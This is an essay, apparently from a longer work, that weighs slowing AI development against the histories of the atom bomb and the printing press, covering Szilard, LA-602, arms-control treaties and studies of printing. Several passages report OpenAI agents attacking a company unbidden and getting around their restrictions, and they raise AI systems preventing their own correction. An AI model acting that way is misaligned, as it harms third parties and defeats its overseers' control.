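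AI could cause a sudden disaster even if its effects were gradual on average. Cotra made this point in her debate with Narayanan, arguing that cautious employers and regulators delay helpful uses of AI but do not delay criminals. *ai is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, calls it a non sequitur to group AI with past technologies because its effects are gradual. Yet the same essay opposes slowing down, arguing that the West's adversaries would carry on, so a person can consider AI exceptional without wanting to slow it.

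*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends the normal-technology view "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Narayanan doubts that even full recursive self-improvement would produce superintelligence, because many of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. But in September he wrote that human control could fail at that point, and that regulating recursive self-improvement would be better than limiting compute. He is one of the best-known critics of alarm about superintelligence, yet he would regulate AI development at the same point as Amodei's "speed limit". He still disagrees with advocates of a general slowdown about everything before that point.

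### Questions for the bomb and the press

To learn anything about slowing AI from the atom bomb or the printing press, one has to ask what caused the outcome in each case and whether the same cause is present now. The following questions help with both:

- *Who built it?* A few governments can negotiate with one another. Hundreds of independent workshops cannot, and neither can companies if the law forbids them to agree.
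- *How fast did it spread?* A slow spread gives people time to notice harm and respond. The time from the first working example to the first copy by a rival matters as much as the time until everyone has one.
- *Could people undo the harm?* If they could, learning from mistakes may have been enough, and the case says little about a technology whose first serious failure might be the last.
- *Could anyone control the inputs?* Scarce materials and large factories give governments something to count and withhold. AI needs advanced chips, which are scarce, but also ideas and model weights, which people can copy.
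- *Did anyone try to slow it, and what happened?* A failed attempt shows that slowing is hopeless only if the reasons for the failure still apply. A successful one may have succeeded because few people wanted the technology anyway.
- *Does it act on its own?* A press prints only what somebody sets in type, and a bomb falls only where somebody sends it. OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. If people kept the older technologies in check because those technologies did nothing by themselves, neither case shows that people could do the same with AI.

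## The comparison with the atom bomb

People compare AI to the atom bomb to argue for speeding it up as well as for slowing it down. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, referring to the wartime effort that built the first atom bombs. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, gives these examples and argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She wants the government to have time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a race would reduce that time.

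Advocates of slowing draw on the same history. Fin Moorhouse of Google DeepMind signed the employees' letter of July 2026 with a comment that Deseret News reprinted. The comment says that the scientists who tested the first nuclear reactor in 1942 built control rods because they feared a runaway reaction, and that "we need control rods for the intelligence explosion". Leo Gao of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares AI that builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction".

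The reactor is a more exact comparison than the bomb. In a chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which split more atoms. Control rods slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago pulled the last rod out a little at a time, measured the reaction at each step, and could predict where it would begin to sustain itself. Because a small share of the neutrons emerge seconds late, the reaction just past that threshold doubled about every two minutes instead of many times a second, which left plenty of time to push the rod back in. By contrast, nobody has a theory that predicts where AI research would become self-sustaining, or how fast it would then go. Even METR's estimate of the speed-up at a single company had a wide range.

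Newspaper columnists prefer the comparison with the scientists' protests. Dobie (2026), in *AI race needs human judgment and restraint*, compares the AI leaders' recent appeals to the 1955 manifesto in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that nuclear weapons could end the human race. One difference, Dobie notes, is that the heads of the AI companies have asked others to stop them, which people who pose a threat rarely do. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws the lesson that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy moral responsibility. Scientists clearly do have that responsibility, but those of the 1940s had much less influence than the article suggests.

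### Selling chips to China

Amodei has also used the comparison, though about exports, not the speed of development. Asked in Davos on January 20, 2026, about American plans to let Nvidia sell H200 processors to China, he replied, "I think this is crazy." He added, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported those words, and eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) includes the end of the remark, about bragging that Boeing had made the casings.

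Jensen Huang of Nvidia responded in April on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. When Patel repeated Amodei's remark, Huang said that "comparing AI to anything that you just mentioned is lunacy". Patel then made his own comparison, between computing power and enriched uranium, and Huang called that "a lousy analogy". NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy* combines the two replies, as though Huang had aimed both at Amodei. Huang returned to the subject at Stanford, where, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*, he said that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics chips and that he recommends them to his own children, but "I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". Stan (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* that Huang and Amodei were still arguing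 in the fall, when Huang pressed Amodei over his warnings at the White House.

Huang is right that a chip is not a bomb, but Amodei was talking about data-center processors like the H200, which few of Huang's billion customers own. Patel's comparison with enriched uranium is closer, because uranium also has peaceful uses, but he was wrong to tell Huang that "we still don't want to send enriched uranium to other countries". Governments routinely allow companies to sell it abroad. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while a bomb needs about 90 percent, and suppliers sell reactor fuel on condition that inspectors can check what happens to it. The nuclear precedent for a material with good and bad uses is therefore sale under inspection, which is neither Amodei's policy nor Huang's.

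Even that precedent fits chips badly. A processor has no equivalent of a safe level of enrichment, since the same H200 can run a hospital's software or help train a dangerous model. The risk depends on how many chips a buyer has and what the buyer does with them. Huang also argued that China can make its own chips, so withholding Nvidia's achieves little. But he told Patel that Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips because they are better. If so, withholding them must slow those companies at least somewhat.

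### A race against a rival that had dropped out

The first attempt to slow the development of nuclear weapons came before anyone had started to build them. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, realized that if each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. On February 2, 1939, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and asked him not to publish results on the question. Szilard's colleagues in America agreed to delay publishing, some reluctantly.

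Joliot-Curie refused because he believed in open science and thought the news was getting out through the press anyway. In April his team published an estimate that each split atom released between three and four neutrons, and that same month German physicists alerted their government to the possibility of a bomb. Szilard and Fermi then published their own results, since they no longer had a secret to protect.

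This is the problem of the single holdout. Joliot-Curie refused to stay silent because he didn't think silence would work, and his refusal made it fail. He was an anti-fascist, not a reckless rival. Germany invaded his country a year later, and he joined the resistance.

Secrecy was more effective from 1940, when American physicists began submitting their papers to a committee before publication. Szilard persuaded Fermi to hold back a finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, rejected it, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the German project. But the secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

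Hatz summarizes two studies of this period that bear on AI. Katja Grace found that Szilard's efforts had at best limited or ambiguous success, though they probably helped later censorship and made physicists more aware of where their work could lead. The philosopher Toby Ord is more skeptical, because Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build something powerful, because key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for it.

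After failing to slow the science, Szilard helped start the race. In August 1939 he drafted the letter, signed by Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb. The fear was reasonable, because Germans had discovered fission, Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, and it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had captured. But in 1942 German officials judged that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept only a modest research program. The US Army took over the American project that same year and began building its enormous factories, so for nearly the whole of the Manhattan Project the Americans were racing a country that had given up on building a bomb during the war.

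They didn't know this until late 1944. An American mission called Alsos had followed the Allied armies across Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. In November it captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined only because he feared a German bomb. He left in December 1944, and he is the only scientist known to have quit the project for reasons of conscience. In an essay forty years later, he wrote that many of his colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, others because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they worried about their careers. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb in July.

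An opponent of slowing can point out that nobody in 1942 could safely have assumed that the Germans would give up on building a bomb. If the Americans had held back and guessed wrong, Hitler might have had the only one. An advocate can answer that the German threat no longer justified the project by December 1944, and that the work continued with barely any change because it served other purposes by then. Both are right, and their points suggest that a developer that justifies its speed by pointing to a rival should find out what the rival is doing and say in advance what news about the rival would lead it to slow down. Anthropic partly does this in its current policy, where it promises a delay if it is ahead and the danger is significant. The policy has less detail on how the company would learn that a rival was willing to slow down too.

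### Why the scientists' objections failed

Scientists at the project's laboratory in Chicago had finished most of their work by early 1945 and had time to think about what came next. In June a committee under the physicist James Franck sent the government a report signed by seven scientists, including Szilard. Eugene Rabinowitch was the main author, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), which he later edited. The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, because the basic science was widely known. The committee warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control and set off an arms race. It proposed first showing the bomb to other countries in an uninhabited place.

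Officials had already decided on June 1 to recommend using the bomb without warning. Four senior scientists, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, then advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. In July Szilard tried again with a petition to President Truman, which had 70 signatures and argued on moral grounds rather than the political grounds of the Franck Report. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition until August 1, and Truman probably never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later.

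The Franck committee was right about the arms race. After Hiroshima, Stalin reportedly told the leaders of his nuclear program that "the balance has been destroyed", and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Groves had thought this might take twenty years. It is much less certain that a demonstration would have prevented the race, since Soviet spies had been reporting on the bomb for years.

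Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021) write that the physicists' wartime efforts to change nuclear policy took place in secrecy, "and all failed". Because the efforts were secret, the public could not support them. Even after Japan surrendered, the Manhattan District, the Army office in charge of the project, wrote to Szilard that the limits on what he could reveal still applied. By then many scientists were speaking out anyway. The Harvard Crimson's *Savants Seek International Atom Control* (1945) reported that 515 scientists at Harvard and MIT had called for international control, but more than 80 percent of the public approved of the bombing. In a history of the scientists' memoranda, Byers (2002) also concludes that they had little success. The scientists mainly argued that the world needed agreements to inspect and control nuclear technology.

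The scientists had the most influence at the beginning, when the government needed them to explain what was possible. By the summer of 1945, the government had factories and a nearly finished weapon, wanted to end the war, and could ignore them. This is a reason to act early on AI. AI researchers are better placed than the Chicago scientists in some ways. They can resign and explain why in public, as Coxon and Benton did, and rival companies compete to hire them. But a rival can also hire their replacements, and Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb.

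### The risk of igniting the atmosphere

In the published comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, Alex Zhao of OpenAI, who signed the letter, compares the AI race to the Manhattan Project. He writes that the project's scientists "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" but tested the bomb anyway. He fears that competition with China will lead AI developers to take similar risks. The actual history differs from his account and is more useful to people who want to slow AI.

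At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atom bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. This would release more heat and make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe checked the numbers and soon concluded that this could not happen. Others went over the question again before the test of July 1945.

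The fullest surviving calculation is Los Alamos report LA-602, written by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller in August 1946. Fusion can spread through the air only if it produces energy faster than the hot gas loses it. The gas loses energy mainly through radiation from fast-moving electrons, which escapes the heated region. The three physicists called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the safety factor. If it stays above 1, the reaction dies out. Even when they assumed that nitrogen fuses much more readily than they thought likely, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, and it got that low only at temperatures far beyond those of any bomb then planned. Another form of energy loss added a further margin. They still called for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

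Accounts differ on how much risk the project's leaders would have accepted:

- Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, wrote in his memoir of 1956 that the bombs must never be made unless the physicists reached a firm conclusion that they could not ignite the air or the sea.
- The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him in 1959 and reported a numerical limit. He would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.
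- Bethe rejected that story in 1976. He said that nobody had calculated any such probability, because the reaction was impossible.

Bethe is the best witness on the physics, and LA-602 contains no probability, so it would be a mistake to quote three in a million as the Manhattan Project's official limit. The figure is still striking when compared with estimates of the risk from AI. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million amounts to an average of 7,000 deaths. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, which is more than 30,000 times as high.

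Physicists could calculate a limit from measured quantities, whereas Hubinger's number was a personal judgment, and other experts would give a far lower one. This weakens the comparison but is hardly reassuring, because it means AI developers have no calculation like LA-602. If they adopted Compton's standard, they would have to stop until they had one. Carlsmith's objection to waiting for a formal proof applies to that standard too.

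A calculation can also be wrong. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. The explosion was two and a half times as large because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Its fallout poisoned Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists who set the safety margin at Los Alamos had also been checking their own project, in secret, on behalf of everyone on Earth. Outside evaluators like those Amodei wants inside AI companies would be an improvement on that arrangement.

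### Attempts at control after 1945

*Fortune* reports that some experts want an AI deal modeled on nuclear arms control. Some nuclear agreements restrict which countries have weapons, and others restrict how many they have. Only a few have restricted how fast the weapons improve, but slowing AI would mean restricting how fast AI improves.

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the first and most ambitious plan to the United Nations. He proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines onward. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that the Americans destroy their bombs first, with inspection to follow. Each plan would have left the other side exposed during the transition, and neither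 was adopted.

Hatz lists several causes that researchers have given for the failure, including the start of the Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, stress that the Soviet government saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. They infer that a rival will not consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. That is awkward for Amodei, who wants both to coordinate with China and to keep democracies ahead. A fairer plan might also have failed, though, because in August 1945 Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb.

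The closest precedent for holding back a more powerful version of a technology is the debate over the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a government committee under Oppenheimer advised unanimously against a crash program to build one. Two of its members, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge would need no inspectors, because other countries could detect a test from a distance. They also thought the risk was tolerable, because the United States could respond to a violation with the atom bombs it already had. Truman rejected the committee's advice in January 1950. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union had a comparable bomb by 1955.

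Nobody knows what would have happened if Truman had agreed. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who designed the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity, and pressed on either way. His account is some of the best historical evidence for racing, because he knew the Soviet program from inside and had no wish to defend it. It is evidence against holding back alone and hoping that a hostile dictator will do the same, but it is less relevant to an agreement that both sides want.

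By 1958 both sides wanted to stop testing, partly because fallout frightened the public. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union halted their tests that year while they negotiated. The pause lasted almost three years without a treaty, and it continued after France tested its first bomb in 1960. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a long series of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. In 1962 the world's nuclear powers set off 178 bombs, more than in any other year. The episode shows that rivals can pause without a treaty. It also supports the fear that progress will jump when a pause ends, because weapons designers had kept working during this one.

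The three governments signed a more durable agreement in 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because instruments could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake and the two superpowers could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The ban greatly reduced fallout but did much less to slow the arms race, since testing moved underground. Well over half of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after the treaty. A limit on AI that covered only what outsiders can easily observe might fail in the same way, by pushing development out of sight.

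A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, which makes it hard to develop radically new warheads with any confidence. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* notes that the US Senate refused to ratify it, but that the United States and the other 186 signatories went on observing it. From 1999 to 2025, only North Korea, which has not signed, tested a bomb. By the 1990s, however, the major powers already had designs that satisfied them, which made it easier to stop improving their weapons.

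The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known success. It recognized five nuclear powers. Other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but more than sixty years later there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

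The treaty only partly explains why fewer countries built the bomb than Kennedy feared. Bombs are expensive and difficult to make, American protection persuaded several allies that they did not need their own, and Kennedy may have been too pessimistic. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and saw that they both gained by keeping other countries from getting the bomb. The treaty also left the superpowers free to keep building warheads, and the world had about 70,000 at the peak in 1986.

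Later treaties helped bring that number down to around 12,000, but those treaties have been disappearing. New START, the last to limit American and Russian long-range weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Its terms allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used. Someone who proposes a nuclear-style agreement on AI is therefore asking governments to repeat something they did under Kennedy, Nixon and Reagan and are now giving up. Still, the nuclear agreements lasted for decades, much longer than the few years some AI developers hope to gain.

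### What carries over to AI

The questions that decide whether a historical case is relevant have these answers for the bomb and for frontier AI:

| | The atom bomb | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who built it? | Governments, with the United States alone until 1949 | Private companies, several of them close together |
| How soon did a rival catch up? | Four years after the first test | Perhaps within weeks, on CA23's estimate of Anthropic's lead |
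| Could people undo the harm? | Not after a nuclear war, but no single test or accident was the end | Possibly not, if a system could prevent its own correction |
| Could anyone control the inputs? | Yes, because bomb material requires large and costly plants | Chips to some extent, but not ideas or copied weights |
| Did anyone try to slow it? | Yes; Szilard and Baruch failed, while later test bans partly worked | Some companies have briefly delayed their own work |
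| Does it act on its own? | No | Yes, as OpenAI's agents did in July |

Private ownership makes AI easier to slow in one way, because a government can regulate companies in its own country more easily than it can restrain its own military. But shareholders lose money when development slows, and they can lobby against a slowdown. AI's everyday benefits are a bigger obstacle. Patients could die because of a year's delay in AI, and customers who already use it would be disappointed, whereas hardly anyone was worse off because a hydrogen bomb arrived a year late. The politics of the test ban were favorable because the tests exposed ordinary people to fallout and brought them no benefit.

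The lessons of the Non-Proliferation Treaty apply less well to AI because models can be copied. A country that steals the design of a bomb still has to spend years producing the uranium or plutonium, while a thief who copies a model's weights needs only the chips to run it. Gibbons quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have nothing comparable to the public release of a powerful model that anyone can use and improve. Once a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, no treaty could undo the release. This is a reason to act before such a model exists, and it makes controls on chips more useful than controls on knowledge.

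Gibbons does find the comparison useful on the question of who decides. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. Most Americans are uncomfortable with this, members of Congress have proposed limits on it, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree. The head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model that might harm millions of people, though the harm would come later, when people misused it. Requiring a second person's consent would not slow AI much, but it would give someone other than the developer the power to slow it.

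This history supports the case for racing in several ways. Voluntary secrecy failed in 1939 because of one honorable scientist in Paris. Sakharov's testimony suggests that a determined rival will exploit restraint. The major agreements came after the Soviet Union had caught up, not while the United States was ahead and offering to share control, so there is little reason to think that a rival far behind would agree to stay there. But if agreement requires rough equality, a country that races to build an overwhelming lead makes agreement harder to reach.

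Deterrence also made racing safer with bombs than it would probably be with AI. Each superpower knew that an attack would lead to its own destruction, and even a large arsenal was survivable as long as nobody used it. AI has no settled equivalent. Governments do not agree on what a decisive AI advantage would look like, and it may be unclear who sent the AI agents behind a cyberattack. Even OpenAI was slow to trace the July attack to its own agents. The threat of retaliation can discourage a government from building or using a dangerous system, but it cannot stop a system that is already out of its developer's control.

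Nuclear safety measures are based on the assumption that the danger lies in what people decide to do with a weapon. From the 1960s, American engineers fitted warheads with locks that open only with a code. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on when rivals can share this kind of safety technology. Ding finds that the more complex the technology, the more the two sides have to trust each other, because each risks exposing its secrets. American and Chinese researchers could sensibly work together on an AI version of the lock. It would have to be much better than the original because an AI system, unlike a warhead, may look for ways around its restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did.

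## The comparison with the printing press

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. Less than seventy years later, Martin Luther used the press to spread a revolt that split the Western church, and in 1687 Isaac Newton used it to publish his laws of motion. Printing contributed to much progress and much bloodshed, so people who want to hurry AI and people who want to slow it can cite the same history. The American economist Tyler Cowen concludes that societies should accept the upheaval for its benefits. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, stresses that the bloodshed came before the progress.

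### Cowen's case for going ahead

Cowen (2023), in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Nobody at the start of printing had any real idea what it would change, and nobody today can foresee the longer-term effects of AI.
2. Printing did far more good than harm, even counting the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao.
3. Every specific prediction about AI, including human extinction, is therefore a distant possibility that should not impress anyone much.
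4. The calm that most Americans have known all their lives is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to keep things as they are.
5. AI promises immense benefits and may prolong American power, whereas waiting would let China shape the technology.

He concludes that "we should take the plunge". He still supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

Cowen understates how much people foresaw. In 1485 the archbishop of Mainz, Gutenberg's city, ordered printers to get approval before publishing translations into German, because he feared what ordinary people would make of religious texts. Luther's German New Testament, which appeared 37 years later, was the kind of book he had worried about. The archbishop did not foresee modern science, so Cowen is right that people did not foresee the full consequences. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in his reply to Cowen, argues that a useful prediction can be broad.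 Someone who watched early humans master fire could have guessed that they would come to dominate other animals. An engineer can also see that a particular wing will break without knowing how air travel will change society. Predicting whether an AI system will obey its developers is more like predicting whether the wing will break.

Cowen doesn't stick to his own agnosticism either. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) predicts that inefficient and government-subsidized parts of the economy will be slow to adopt AI. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that he had told an audience that "AI will not bring mass unemployment". He may be right about both, but he can't know these things if, as he holds, nobody can see past the short term.

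Hardly anyone disputes that printing was worth having. Cowen writes that anyone replaying history "would take the printing press in a heartbeat", and Mowshowitz agrees. But this judgment, like Bostrom's 97 percent figure, compares having a technology with never having it, rather than with getting it later. If Gutenberg had been ten years slower, Europe might have had both its religious wars and its scientific revolution ten years later.

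### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Cowen's step from "nobody can predict this" to "extinction is a distant possibility" drew the sharpest criticism. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander tries three ways of repairing the argument and rejects them all.

One way to repair the argument is to point out that many inventions have appeared and none has wiped out humanity. Alexander replies that, by his count, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, and the predecessor died out each time. The first record suggests a risk near zero, and the second a risk near 100 percent. Choosing between these records requires an argument, which Cowen does not give.

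Another way to repair the argument is to count possible futures, but this fails because the futures are not equally likely. By this method, if extinction is only one of a hundred futures, its chance is perhaps 1 percent. Alexander asks the reader to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, traders or long dead, but adding more harmless possibilities to this list does not make the ship safer.

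The last way to repair the argument is to assume a danger is zero until somebody proves it exists. Alexander compares this to doctors early in the coronavirus pandemic who told people to relax because there was no evidence that the virus spread between humans, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

Alexander is right that uncertainty alone cannot justify a low estimate. His own rule for total uncertainty, which is to assign a statement a 50 percent chance, has a similar flaw, because the estimate depends on how the question divides the possible outcomes. A person who knows nothing would say 50 percent if asked whether AI will kill everyone, but might say a third if asked whether it will kill everyone, make everyone immortal or do neither. Alexander doesn't rely on this rule for AI, though. He put the chance of extinction at 33 percent after thinking about the subject at length.

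Cowen does have a good point about how people reach such numbers. Destruction is easy to describe, while nobody can describe in advance how a complicated society will hold together, so someone who broods on the future may grow steadily more pessimistic. Mowshowitz answers that his fear does not depend on any detailed story. Cowen sees extinction as one narrow possibility among many, but Mowshowitz thinks that once something more capable than people makes the important decisions, most outcomes will be bad for people, and the good ones will need specific things to go right. They can settle this only by arguing about how AI systems that capable would behave, which Cowen wants to avoid.

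Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is no longer an option. Mowshowitz replies that if everyone must fly eventually, people should work on the plane's safety before they board. The end of the earlier stability shows that change is coming, but not that it must come at a particular speed.

The editor who introduced a reprint of Cowen (2023) took him to mean that AI "cannot and will not be stopped". Cowen came close to that position himself in the summer of 2026, when a friend asked what could stop AI or significantly slow it and he answered, "Not much." He thinks that even if some AI companies went bankrupt, the technology would keep advancing, as the internet did after the dot-com crash. That claim is about the economics of AI, and the history of printing can provide little support for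 it.

### Harari's first two centuries

In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, Harari uses printing to argue against the belief that more information brings more truth. In an interview that Coconote transcribed, he says that almost 200 years passed between the invention of print and the flowering of the scientific revolution, and that the main effects of print in the meantime were religious wars and witch hunts.

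Harari's favorite example is *The Hammer of Witches*, a manual for hunting witches that the friar Heinrich Kramer wrote in the 1480s. Wink (2025) reports in *Information has no essential link to truth* that it sold far more copies than the 1543 book in which Copernicus put the sun at the center of the planets. Harari gives a general reason in his conversation with Gardels, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. Truth takes work to establish and is often complicated and sometimes painful, while fiction is easy to produce and can be as simple and flattering as its author likes. In a passage that Current (2025) quotes, he warns that a freer flow of information can "just as easily" spread lies. *AI futures* (2026) points out that, as a result, answering dangerous speech with more speech may not be enough.

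Comparing sales is a misleading way to judge influence, however. Copernicus wrote for people who could follow difficult mathematics, and he needed only a few hundred of them. The astronomer Owen Gingerich spent decades tracking down surviving copies for *The Book Nobody Read* (2004) and found notes in the margins by many of the leading astronomers of the next generations. Printing let astronomers in different countries work from the same text and tables.

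Harari told Gardels that societies need institutions such as universities, newspapers and courts to do the expensive work of finding the truth. He doesn't conclude that somebody should have stopped Gutenberg. His history is therefore an argument for building institutions, and it supports slowing AI only if those institutions take longer to build than AI takes to do serious harm. They took a long time to build in Europe, where the first printed weekly newspaper appeared in 1605 and the first scientific journals in 1665.

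### What researchers have measured

Economists and sociologists have tested parts of both accounts. The main difficulty is that printers chose where to work. If they preferred towns that were already rich or rebellious, those towns would have grown or turned Protestant faster even without a press.

In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), the economist Jeremiah Dittmar compared European cities that had a printing press by 1500 with those that did not. The two groups had grown at similar rates before printing. From 1500 to 1600, the average city grew by about 30 percent, and cities with early presses grew by about 21 percentage points more than the others. When he compared each group with its own earlier growth, the advantage rose to at least 35 points.

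Dittmar also used each city's distance from Mainz. The first printers were mostly Gutenberg's associates and people they had trained, so nearby cities tended to get presses earlier, for a reason that had little to do with their prospects. Distance from Mainz did not predict growth before printing, but it did predict which cities got a press and which grew afterward. The press therefore probably caused at least some of the growth, which contradicts Harari's picture of two centuries in which print brought mostly misery.

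But a city's population can grow without its people living better. Dittmar notes that economists have found no evidence of an effect from printing in measures of average income or productivity for the period. Some of the growth may also have come from people moving between towns. His method therefore shows what a city lost by falling behind its neighbors, not what Europe would have lost if every city had waited. This is useful for arguing against slowing down alone, but gives little support to arguments against slowing down together.

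In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), Jared Rubin, also an economist, used distance from Mainz in the same way to test whether printing helped the Reformation. He found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. Mainz lay within the Holy Roman Empire, where a weak central government let many towns and princes choose their own religion, so being near Mainz might have encouraged Protestantism even without a press. Rubin allowed for several differences of this kind, such as whether a town governed itself, but he may have missed others. His result is good evidence that printing helped to split the church, but not that it caused the wars that followed, since rulers also fought over land and power.

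*Ideational diffusion and the great witch hunt in Central Europe* (Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao, 2024) followed 553 cities from 1400 to 1679. It found that witch trials increased after new editions of Kramer's *The Hammer of Witches* appeared, and that cities also copied their neighbors. The book gave judges both a theory of witchcraft and a procedure for questioning and convicting suspects. European courts eventually tried about 90,000 people as witches and executed roughly half of them.

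The timing suggests that the book contributed to the persecution but doesn't prove it, because printers reprint a book when people already want to read about its subject. Nobody printed *The Hammer of Witches* for about fifty years after 1520, and the worst persecution came after 1560, when most of the book's early readers were dead. *Witch Trials* (2018), by Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ, examined the trials of more than 43,000 people in 21 countries and found that witch-hunting was most intense where Catholics and Protestants competed hardest for followers. If this competition drove the persecution, printing may have done more harm by helping to create the competition than by spreading Kramer's manual.

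These studies support Cowen on the benefits and Harari on the turmoil. None estimates how a slower spread of printing would have changed either. That depends on whether people would have used the extra time to prepare, and the best evidence on this comes from the governments and churches that tried to hold the press back.

### Attempts to control the press

The popes began issuing a list of forbidden books for the whole Catholic Church in 1559 and did not abolish it until 1966. *Freedom of the Press?*, by Sascha Becker, Francisco Pino and Jordi Vidal-Robert (2021), examines the books that the church banned in its struggle against Protestantism. It finds that the bans reduced the printing of forbidden authors but also hindered the spread of knowledge and the growth of cities. The church was therefore able to restrain the press, but doing so harmed people in Catholic cities.

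The Catholic Church's power over books ended where local officials would not enforce its rules. In 1616, 73 years after Copernicus's book first appeared, the church suspended it pending corrections. Gingerich found that owners in Italy had often made the required changes in their copies, but owners elsewhere had mostly ignored them. In Protestant Oxford, the first librarian of the Bodleian used the church's lists of forbidden books as a guide to what to buy.

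The closest parallel in the history of print to a limit on computing power is the English government's attempt to restrict printing equipment as well as content. In 1557 it gave the Stationers' Company, a London guild, control over nearly all printing, and in return the guild searched for unlicensed presses. A decree of 1637 allowed only about twenty master printers in London.

In 1641 Parliament abolished the court that enforced these rules. The number of surviving titles rose from fewer than 900 in 1640 to about 4,000 in 1642, which suggests that the limits had worked, though people also had more to argue about as civil war approached. Parliament soon restored licensing, then let it lapse for good in 1695. The House of Commons complained mainly about the guild's monopoly, the delays and the searches, and said little about the principle of free speech. Newspapers multiplied after licensing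 ended, and no disaster followed.

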